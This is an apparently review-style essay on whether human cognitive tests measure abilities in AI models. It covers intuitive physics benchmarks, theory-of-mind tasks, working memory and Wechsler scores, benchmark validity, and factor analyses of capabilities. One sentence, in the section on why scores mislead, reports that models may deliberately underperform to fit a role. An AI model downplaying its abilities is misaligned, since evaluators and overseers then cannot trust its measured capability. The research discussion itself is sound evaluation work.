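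DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the most ambitious plan. One part of its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, aimed to build machines that matched what an 18-month-old knows about objects, agents and places, which are three of Spelke's systems. The other part aimed to build machines that could answer common-sense questions by learning from the web. Language models soon became very good at answering such questions without first learning what an 18-month-old knows.

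### V-JEPA learns from ordinary video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a Meta model with no built-in knowledge of objects. During training, its developers block out part of a video, and the model predicts a numerical summary of the missing part. It also learns how to make these summaries, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf in a film of a tree on a windy day, but V-JEPA can ignore the leaves.

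V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored lower on two other sets of clips, GRASP (66%) and InfLevel (62%). A pixel-predicting model and two multimodal models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. On IntPhys's private test, V-JEPA equalled or outperformed people recruited online. Both made more mistakes when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

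On GRASP, V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs about support right (an unsupported object should fall), but it did not do significantly better than an untrained network on solidity, collisions or colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may process too few frames per second to track a collision, or that a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still got more than 70% right on every IntPhys property. A five-month-old has been awake for far longer than that. But the researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model must have gone through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, while an infant sees each event once.

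Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. This seems right for machines, at least for the properties V-JEPA learned. Their result is weaker evidence about infants, because a system's ability to learn something from video doesn't show that babies learn it that way. The chicks raised in the dark could represent hidden objects without anything like V-JEPA's video training.

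### IntPhys 2

Some of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,416 realistic clips of about ten seconds each, many with a moving camera. In one set of four, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way. If the ball keeps going straight, the clip is possible without the brick and impossible with it. Other sets test the understanding that objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move continuously.

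| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. V-JEPA 2 got 291 of 506 pairs right on the main set (57.5%), more than luck would usually produce. But Bordes and colleagues tried most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. On the held-out set, which they ran only once, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 18 attempts.

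The comparison with people isn't exact. Each person judged one clip at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, but the human score is a majority vote of three people. Participants also watched ten normal clips first to get used to the simulation.

The models may have failed because they have poor memories. V-JEPA usually processes only three or four seconds of video at once, so it may no longer have a record of an object that disappeared earlier. Gemini's software took one frame per second, and the researchers had to stretch the clips to give it more. A model with such a short memory could expect hidden objects to persist and still fail because it had lost track of which object was hidden. The failure matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model can follow a real scene, but the remedy for a poor memory would differ from the remedy for not expecting objects to persist.

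### Does the error occur in the right place?

Scores based on prediction error depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the number of frames that produced the best result for each property. They did the same for the untrained networks, which makes the comparison fair but probably raises both scores. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used the same number of frames for every GRASP clip, and V-JEPA scored 50.7% instead of 66%.

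A model can also get the right answer for an irrelevant reason. If a ball vanishes, the prediction error should be largest where the ball ought to be. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and compared the error there with the error across the whole picture. For one model partway through its training, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs.

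A model trained on video from cameras on children's heads got about 80% of the continuity pairs in Physical Concepts right when Xu and Cai counted the whole picture, but only 54% when they counted just the relevant part. Much of its apparent success therefore depended on the rest of the scene. The original V-JEPA improved from about 68% to 73% on the same pairs when they counted just the relevant part, so the rest of the scene can't explain its success. Adolph and Schmuckler's complaint that total looking time leaves out where infants look also applies to tests of machines.

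Researchers had hoped that a child's view of the world would teach these models more than internet video does. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from three children's head cameras. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of mostly ordinary video, scored 52% in their test. Because every model scored close to 50%, the results can't show which kind of video is better.

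Xu and Cai used easier tests. Their model, trained on a larger collection of head-camera video, scored in the mid-50s on IntPhys and near 50% on Physical Concepts, well below the original V-JEPA. But V-JEPA was about seven times as large and had processed about 100 times as many clips in training, so the children's video may not explain the gap. Su and colleagues suggest that children learn physics partly by connecting what they see with how they move, and head-camera video leaves out most of the information about movement.

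### Twelve abilities and 230 models

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos to test 12 abilities. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 prompts. To stop a model from raising its score by always choosing the same option, they asked each multiple-choice question several times, with the answers in a different order each time.

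They also collected answers from 20 people online and reported a human average of 87%. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 75%. The table shows six of the 12 abilities.

| | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Taking another person's point of view | 92% | 43% | 55% |
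| Understanding intentions | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Models generally did worse on abilities that children develop early than on those they develop later. For example, they could match or beat people at understanding what a tool is for, but they often lost track of a ball under a cup. Larger models were usually better, but for seven of the nine earlier abilities, size helped much less than for the later ones. Models that reason at length before answering showed no significant advantage on 11 of the 12 abilities.

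Li and colleagues use "core knowledge" more broadly than Spelke does. They based their list on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought children's abilities develop in stages. It includes conservation, such as knowing that pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change how much there is. Children typically take several years to understand this. GPT-4o's biggest deficit was in taking another person's point of view. Neither this ability nor conservation is one of Spelke's six systems. GPT-4o's poor score on object permanence is better evidence that it lacks core knowledge in her sense.

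Some of the published figures also look odd. Seven models score high on taking another person's point of view and very low on understanding intentions, the reverse of the usual pattern, which GPT-4o and o1 follow. Most of the seven are reasoning models, yet Li and colleagues say that reasoning models were worse at taking another person's point of view. The figures for these seven models may be in the wrong columns.

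People did well without a reminder of the concept behind a question, but the models' average accuracy rose by more than six percentage points when they got a brief explanation of it. This suggests that some models had relevant knowledge but didn't use it unless reminded.

### The bridge that really gets narrower

A model can answer a question about a familiar optical illusion by repeating an answer from its training data. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered pictures so that the familiar answer became wrong, a method they call *concept hacking*.

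One picture shows a bridge stretching out to sea. It looks narrower in the distance, but its real width doesn't change. The altered picture changes only the bridge, which really does get narrower. A model that understands perspective should answer both versions correctly. A model that ignores the picture and gives the same answer both times will get exactly one right and score 50%. It will get only the original right if it has memorised the standard explanation, and only the altered version right if it treats distant things as really smaller.

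GPT-4o repeated the standard explanation when shown the altered bridge: "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width".

Li and colleagues made 45 of these pairs. Most models did worse than people but better than chance on both versions, so they weren't relying entirely on memorised answers. People were about equally accurate on both versions, but almost none of the models were. Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4o was one of those that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. With only 45 pairs, getting two more questions right raises a score by more than four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

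### Do newer models still fail?

The 2026 studies still found these deficits, but they didn't test the strongest models. Nobody appears to have published results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 on IntPhys 2 or on Li and colleagues' questions.

Video models still do much better in simple scenes than in complicated ones. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error consistently rose when objects jumped to random places in three simple simulated worlds. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2's realistic clips using a *probe*, a small program trained to read a model's internal numbers. The probe distinguished possible events from impossible ones only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It correctly identified a clip's visual style, out of four, about 98% of the time.

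In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2 rose from 41% with a simple probe to 78% with one that could follow changes over time. The score fell by about 24 points when the researchers shuffled the frames, so the order of events mattered. The model may therefore contain useful information that simpler tests miss. But all the published scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test set of only 51 items. The probes also learn from labelled examples, so their success isn't quite the same as the model detecting an impossible event by itself.

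Multimodal models have done poorly on related tests. *WorldBench* (2026) tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions about everyday physics, and all did only slightly better than chance. *PhysMind* (2026) tested models including the newer GPT-5.5 on pairs of clips in which the objects started in the same place but differed in a hidden property such as friction. The model had to predict both outcomes correctly. GPT-5.5 did so for 22.4% of pairs, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. Predicting these outcomes is considerably harder than knowing that a hidden ball still exists, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 lacks object permanence.

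Developers can also train models for these tests. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) provides a 300-question test of object permanence and solidity for models that generate video, along with 1.5 million training examples. A model trained on these examples got the best results in its category. The training may have taught it that objects persist, or just how objects behave in the test's six types of task. Researchers would have to try it on very different scenes to find out.

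### A fragile foundation or another route?

Li and colleagues think weak core knowledge helps explain why models that do well on difficult exams fail when a simple situation changes slightly. If so, adult-level skills in a machine may be less reliable than they look. A warehouse robot might plan a day's deliveries well, then lose track of a box when another box hides it.

Machines might instead acquire the same skills in a different order. Children learn about objects long before they can read, whereas a language model may learn from thousands of physics textbooks before it processes a picture of a ball. Li and colleagues accept that there may be other routes to AGI, but they suggest that core knowledge may reflect principles that any intelligent learner needs, since other animals have it too. If so, a machine that took a different route would still acquire it.

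Their own results are inconclusive. Models that were good at object permanence weren't much better at the later abilities, which suggests that the later abilities don't depend on it. Scores on most of the 12 abilities did predict scores on other public tests, but a better-trained model tends to do better on many tests, so these correlations don't show that one ability depends on another.

Core knowledge does not seem to be necessary for every higher ability, since models that did badly at following hidden objects could do advanced mathematics and write working programs. It more plausibly matters for tasks involving physical things, particularly unfamiliar ones.

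Training experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on object permanence and another on the same amount of unrelated video, then test both on physical tasks that neither had practised, such as working out how to repair a machine. If the skills depend on core knowledge, the copy trained on object permanence should make fewer mistakes, especially when the machine is unfamiliar. If the other copy did just as well, that would suggest that models acquire these skills in another way.

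Researchers could also test whether a model uses this knowledge by removing it. In *Causal Physics Steering*, a probe could tell possible clips from impossible ones with up to 70% accuracy, but its accuracy fell nearly to chance after the researchers removed two or three patterns from the model's internal activity. Researchers could remove the same patterns while the model works on harder physical tasks and check whether its performance drops more than when they remove a few random patterns, since any damage might make the model worse.

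A simpler check is to give a model the same problem in several forms. If it knows where the ball is when it reads a description but not when it watches a video, it probably has trouble seeing or remembering the scene rather than understanding that objects persist. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can keep track of objects on a grid. If it failed with real objects on video, better vision or memory might fix the problem. If it failed in every form but could still do everything else people can, Li and colleagues would be wrong that every route to AGI leads to core knowledge.

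## What a correct answer on a human test shows

Most people find it hard to repeat seven digits after hearing them once, because they have to keep the digits in mind after the examiner stops speaking. A language model gets the digits as text, which is still in its input when it answers, as if it were reading a phone number off a note. The same score is therefore evidence of a good working memory in a person but not in a model.

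Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave this digit-span test to ten models. All ten repeated nine digits, the longest sequence on the test, which only 17.5% of people in their late twenties manage. Repeating digits backwards is more informative, because a model can't do it just by copying. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, repeated nine digits forwards but could reverse only three, which about 98% of people that age can do. The backward test measures how well a language model rearranges text, but not how much it can hold in mind.

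A closer equivalent of the human test would require the model to remember something that isn't in its input. For example, a tester could ask it to choose a number without writing it down, then ask questions about the number. Even this would work only if the model had no hidden notes where it could write the number.

Language models do make human-like mistakes on another working-memory test, the N-back task. In the 2-back version, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. After R, T, K, R, the right answer is no, because the letter two places back is T. But people often say yes, because there was an R three places back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the task. In the 2-back version, they typically answered yes wrongly for 79% of letters that matched the one three places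 back, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

The letters were all still in the input, so forgetting can't explain the models' errors. Gong found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell real matches from near misses almost perfectly, even on most of the trials the model got wrong. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons, while sharpening the model's attention barely helped. The models had the right information, but the other letters interfered with their use of it. Many psychologists explain human errors on the task in a similar way, so a mistake on N-back may be better evidence of what people and models have in common than a perfect digit span. However, the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the strongest models may not make these mistakes.

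### The Wechsler test

Digit span is part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned much of its fourth edition into prompts, had clinical psychologists mark the answers, and compared the models' scores with those of people aged 25 to 29. They left out the processing speed tests, which they couldn't give to a model in anything like the usual way, so no model got an overall IQ. The table shows the percentiles for four of the ten models.

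| | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | above 99.9 | below 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | above 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |
| Gemini Nano | 23 | 37 | not tested |

GPT-4o scored 83 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning, on a scale where the average is 100. Only about 0.2% of the people used to set the norms had a gap that large, and a psychologist who saw it in a patient might suspect an injury or bad eyesight. Gemini Nano's scores were even more unusual, at the 99.9th percentile for general knowledge but the 0.1th for explaining how two things are alike. Wide general knowledge suggests that a person can learn from ordinary life, but it is much weaker evidence of that ability in a model trained on a vast amount of text.

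The perceptual tests include choosing the piece that completes a pattern and saying what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow. A model could fail these because it can't reason about shapes or because it can't make out the picture.

A follow-up study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), helps to separate these explanations. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues wrote harder questions of the same kinds and gave them to newer models. The questions included 39 algebra problems, each with a version in words and a version in pictures. In an easy one, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses on a scale, and the model has to say what would balance a single triangle.

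| Correct answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing patterns | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many problems in words as in pictures, although the mathematics was the same, so much of its difficulty was with the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 right in both forms. The paper says that visual organisation "remained largely stagnant", possibly because of a basic limitation in the models' design, but its results look more like slow improvement.

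The new scores are percentages of correct answers rather than human percentiles. The study reports no human results for the new questions, so it can't show whether 80% on pattern completion is above or below an average adult's score.

The new memory questions use sequences of up to 1,600 items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly. But a typical question shows a sequence and asks which of four options matches it. A person could answer by comparing the printed sequence with each option, without memorizing it.

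### False beliefs and small alterations

Tests of theory of mind raise the same problem. In a standard *false-belief task*, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. A child who says that John will look in the basket can distinguish what John believes from what is true.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. He reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, like a child of three and a half, and that a later version solved 70%, like a six-year-old. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives his early result for GPT-3.5 as 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old.

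Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of these stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that she shouldn't believe this:

- When the bag was transparent, the model still put the probability of "chocolate" at 95%.
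- When Sam couldn't read, it was 98%.
- When a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, it was 97%.
- When she had filled the bag and written the label herself, it was 87%.

In the story about the cat, the model gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was still in the basket, even though he had moved it himself. The model seems to have learned that characters in such stories are mistaken, without tracking what each character knew.

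Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than an average score suggests. He compares the model to a machine that answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but can't calculate 213 × 261. He argues that we shouldn't describe this machine as 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because it has probably memorised the easy answers.

Kosinski later made his test much stricter and gave the paper a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. The test had 640 prompts, 16 per task, and a model solved a task only if it answered all 16 correctly. In the 2024 journal version, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

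The fall from 93% to 20% shows how much a score depends on the controls, but GPT-3.5 may still have answered most of the questions correctly. A model that gave the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only 0.9^16 = 19% of the time. Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but children might do considerably worse if they also had to get 16 answers right.

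### Later studies of theory of mind

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models with 613 people on 192 short stories in which someone moves an object. In half of the stories, a character sees the move. The researchers also varied which location was mentioned first and which last, because a model might otherwise succeed by naming the most recent one. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Only 14 of the 41 models gave clearly different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move.

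Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story ended with "John thinks" than when it ended with "John looks in the", so a human score on this task isn't a pure measure of theory of mind either. Larger models did better on the whole, and the largest tested had only 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show that leading commercial models would fail.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played. The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned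 from text about the usual game. GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned at different depths and did better than the 184 human players.

These games make it harder to succeed by remembering a familiar story, but people and models did not play under equal conditions. People had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models got a written record of them, the same advantage they have on digit span.

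Sohail and colleagues also tried a prompt that made a model predict its opponent's choice before acting. In the inspection game, this raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Yet Gemini's predictions were worse than guessing, so accurate predictions can't explain its improvement. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini just by making it less repetitive.

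Failures can be equally misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared two families of models with 1,907 people. One task was to recognise a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or embarrassing without realising it. GPT models did badly because they tended not to commit to a conclusion, even though they could make the necessary inference. LLaMA2 did better than people, but follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to answer that characters didn't know things, so it may not have been able to recognise a faux pas.

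### Why scores mislead, and what testers can do

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tasks, a problem known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that a high score on a familiar exam doesn't show the same ability as a person's first attempt. The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, but new questions can still pose a familiar kind of problem. A model trained on thousands of stories in which someone moves a hidden object may have learned the plot, whatever the object is. Ullman was reluctant to publish a systematic set of variations because developers could train a model on it. That concern is reasonable, but a few hand-picked failures can't show how often a model fails.

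To check whether a model used a shortcut, a tester can change the detail on which the answer depends, or add controls such as Kosinski's true-belief stories. (The ARC puzzles had a similar problem with unintended rules.) But a change may introduce a new difficulty. When Ullman put the cat on the basket instead of in it, GPT-3.5 may have failed because it didn't understand "on", as he acknowledges. People should therefore take the altered tests too. Ullman relied on earlier research with children to argue that his changes were easy, but the people in the study by Trott and colleagues got about 17% of even fairly ordinary stories wrong.

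Small changes of format can change a model's answer. Ullman's paper first reported an extra failure that turned out to depend on a double space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 favoured "chocolate" with two spaces before one sentence and "popcorn" with one. Testers can check for this by trying several layouts.

When people and models take a test under very different conditions, such as whether the digits stay visible, the conditions need to be matched. Testers could let people see the digits too, but then nearly everyone would pass and the test would be useless. They could instead restrict what the model can see. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) found that deleting distant text made models better at predicting how people read. Such limits may be useful for studying human memory, but they are a poor way to find out what a machine can do, because nobody would use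 the machine that way.

**Human norms.** Intelligence tests rely on the assumption that questions people find hard are hard for every test-taker. In the 2026 study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. Knowing the word "investiture" suggests that a person has read a lot and learned well from it, but a correct answer is weak evidence of ability in a model that gets almost every word right. The researchers therefore scaled their new test to the performance of models instead of people. The new test is better for comparing models, but it doesn't provide the comparison with humans that a definition of AGI needs.

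A model may fail a test of an ability it has. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues kept some of the examiner's spoken instructions in their digit-span prompts. Some models replied that they couldn't hear, and one answered "Okay, I'm listening!" instead of repeating the numbers. Models may also underperform to fit a character they are playing, as *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes.

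Better prompts and more than one input format can prevent many of these failures, but a prompt can also supply some of the reasoning being tested. Sohail and colleagues' prompt told models to predict the opponent's choice, which is much of what a good player has to think of. A test of whether a model reasons about its opponent without help should omit this hint for both people and models.

**Too few kinds of task.** No single test avoids all these problems, so testers need several for each ability. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends copying researchers who study animals. They try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and gradually build a case from different kinds of evidence. More tests help only if they have different weaknesses. Ten written stories about hidden objects could all reward the same shortcut,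 so matching results from a story and a game are better evidence than matching results from two stories.

### How benchmark designers handle validity

Many designers of AI tests don't check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed down more than 46,000 papers by keyword and with the help of a language model, then divided the final set among 29 expert reviewers.

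The review found that 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 32% compared models with people. 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the other papers could not easily judge whether a small difference between models was real.

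About 38% of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Because it bans calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well without being able to handle larger numbers. This matters little for human test-takers, since someone who can solve the problems can usually do longer calculations with a calculator or more time.

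They advise defining the ability, choosing questions that represent it, and measuring any other skills the test requires. For example, if a reasoning test requires answers in a strict format, testers should check separately whether the model can produce that format. This approach would have identified the models that tried to listen to their digits. Measuring every other skill would be hard, though, because understanding even a simple story requires language, attention and general knowledge.

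In the review, two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This makes the exact percentages less certain, although disagreements between reviewers can't explain gaps this large. The review ends in 2024, so it can't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

### Behaviour or mechanism

Kosinski argued that if future models pass every false-belief test, including Ullman's alterations, people would have to either accept that models have theory of mind or admit that the tests don't measure it properly. He accepted the first conclusion.

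Ullman rejects the choice, because he thinks a test can be valid for children but not for machines. Similarly, a temperature of 39°C is good evidence that a child is ill, but a stone at 39°C has probably just been in the sun. The thermometer is accurate in both cases, but doctors can infer illness from the child's reading because of what they know about children. Psychologists likewise know that children hear far less language than a model reads in training, and they have good reason to think that children's minds work differently from models.

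Ullman also cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If a sensor detects a customer and triggers a recording of "have a nice day", the recording isn't being friendly, although a shop assistant who says the same words may be.

The best argument on the other side builds on Chen and colleagues' point that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour. People also don't normally deny that someone has an ability because they use a different method. Someone who multiplies by picturing an abacus can still multiply, even if everyone else uses pencil and paper. If a machine could always work out what people believed, it would be odd to say that it lacked the ability just because it worked differently from a brain.

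Kosinski adds that models may work more like human minds than critics assume. He told PsyPost (2025) that human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so a model must represent these processes to predict what someone will write next. This is a good reason to look for these representations, but it doesn't prove they exist. A sailor can predict the tides from a printed table without knowing anything about the moon, and a model might similarly predict words from patterns only loosely connected to the writer's thoughts.

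The two sides disagree less than it seems about what testers should do. Any test covers only a few of the tasks that require an ability. GPT-3.5 answered correctly on Kosinski's original story but failed when the bag was transparent, so someone who cared only about behaviour would also have reason to doubt its ability. Knowing the mechanism helps predict what a system will do in untested cases. A model that keeps track of what each character has seen should cope with a new story, but one that looks for the word on the label probably won't.

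So when deciding whether a machine has an ability, the mechanism matters mainly as evidence about untested behaviour. It might matter for its own sake to someone asking whether the machine has beliefs or experiences.

Researchers have begun to collect this kind of evidence. Gong showed that models held information they failed to use, which their answers alone could not have revealed. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that models reuse the internal representation of a simple belief for beliefs about other people's beliefs. As with object permanence, researchers have to alter a model's internal activity to check that it uses the information they find there. Companies usually withhold the access this requires for their strongest models, so outside testers must rely on behaviour, even if they think the mechanism matters.

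## Whether abilities group in machines as they do in people

A psychologist who tests a child for an hour can predict quite a lot about how the child would do on other tests, which is why CHC theory can describe the mind with a fairly short list of abilities. Machines may not follow the same pattern. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the AGI Score and zero for long-term memory storage.

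Researchers study how abilities group in machines by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate the correlations between columns. Then they use factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to see how few dimensions can reproduce the table. If models resembled people, reasoning tests would correlate more closely with one another than with tests of knowledge, and the factors would look like the broad CHC abilities.

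### The first two studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

Comprehension and reasoning have rough equivalents in CHC theory, but language modelling doesn't. The tasks didn't always group as a psychologist would expect. Spotting toxic comments, which Burnell had classed as comprehension, loaded on the reasoning factor, while two deduction tasks loaded on it only weakly. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

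The sample had only 29 models, tested on almost as many tasks, and 17 of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted the data rather poorly. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found similar factors.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied a much larger sample of 591 models and chose 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain-specific knowledge, and reading and writing. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

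The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with all four, it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model had the general factor and a weaker one that combined knowledge with reading and writing, two abilities that are also hard to separate in people.

The reasoning tests were the biggest problem. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning, but at 0.95 with a reading test. Either fluid reasoning isn't a single ability in language models, or HellaSwag doesn't measure it. Ilić and Gignac admit that their reasoning tests weren't very good, and two of the three were mathematical. So their study is better evidence for a general factor than against the CHC abilities.

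They also partly explain why the correlations are higher than in people. Half of their tests had 300 or more questions, and a model doesn't get tired or distracted, so luck had little effect on its scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

### One factor, three or eight

Later studies differ on the number of factors, but most find one that is much larger than the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even larger one, though with only 19 models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) needed three components to summarise a public leaderboard. *From Benchmarks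 to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used the widest range of tests, and an earlier version of the paper (2025) found eight skills.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, plus one smaller factor |
| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | Components of 76%, 15% and 6% |
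| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because principal components summarise all the variance in the scores, while factors summarise only the variance the tests share. The choice of tests matters even more, because a study with six benchmarks can't find eight skills, and ten similar benchmarks will probably reveal only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to narrow sets of benchmarks and to the changing set of models available for testing.

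Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component explained about half the variance in scores across its benchmarks. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the lowest.

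The second-largest difference between models seems to reflect which company made them and what it chose to work on, rather than anything like a human broad ability. Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

Epoch AI separately compared how 15 benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Abilities group only slightly by subject, so a model's rank on one coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

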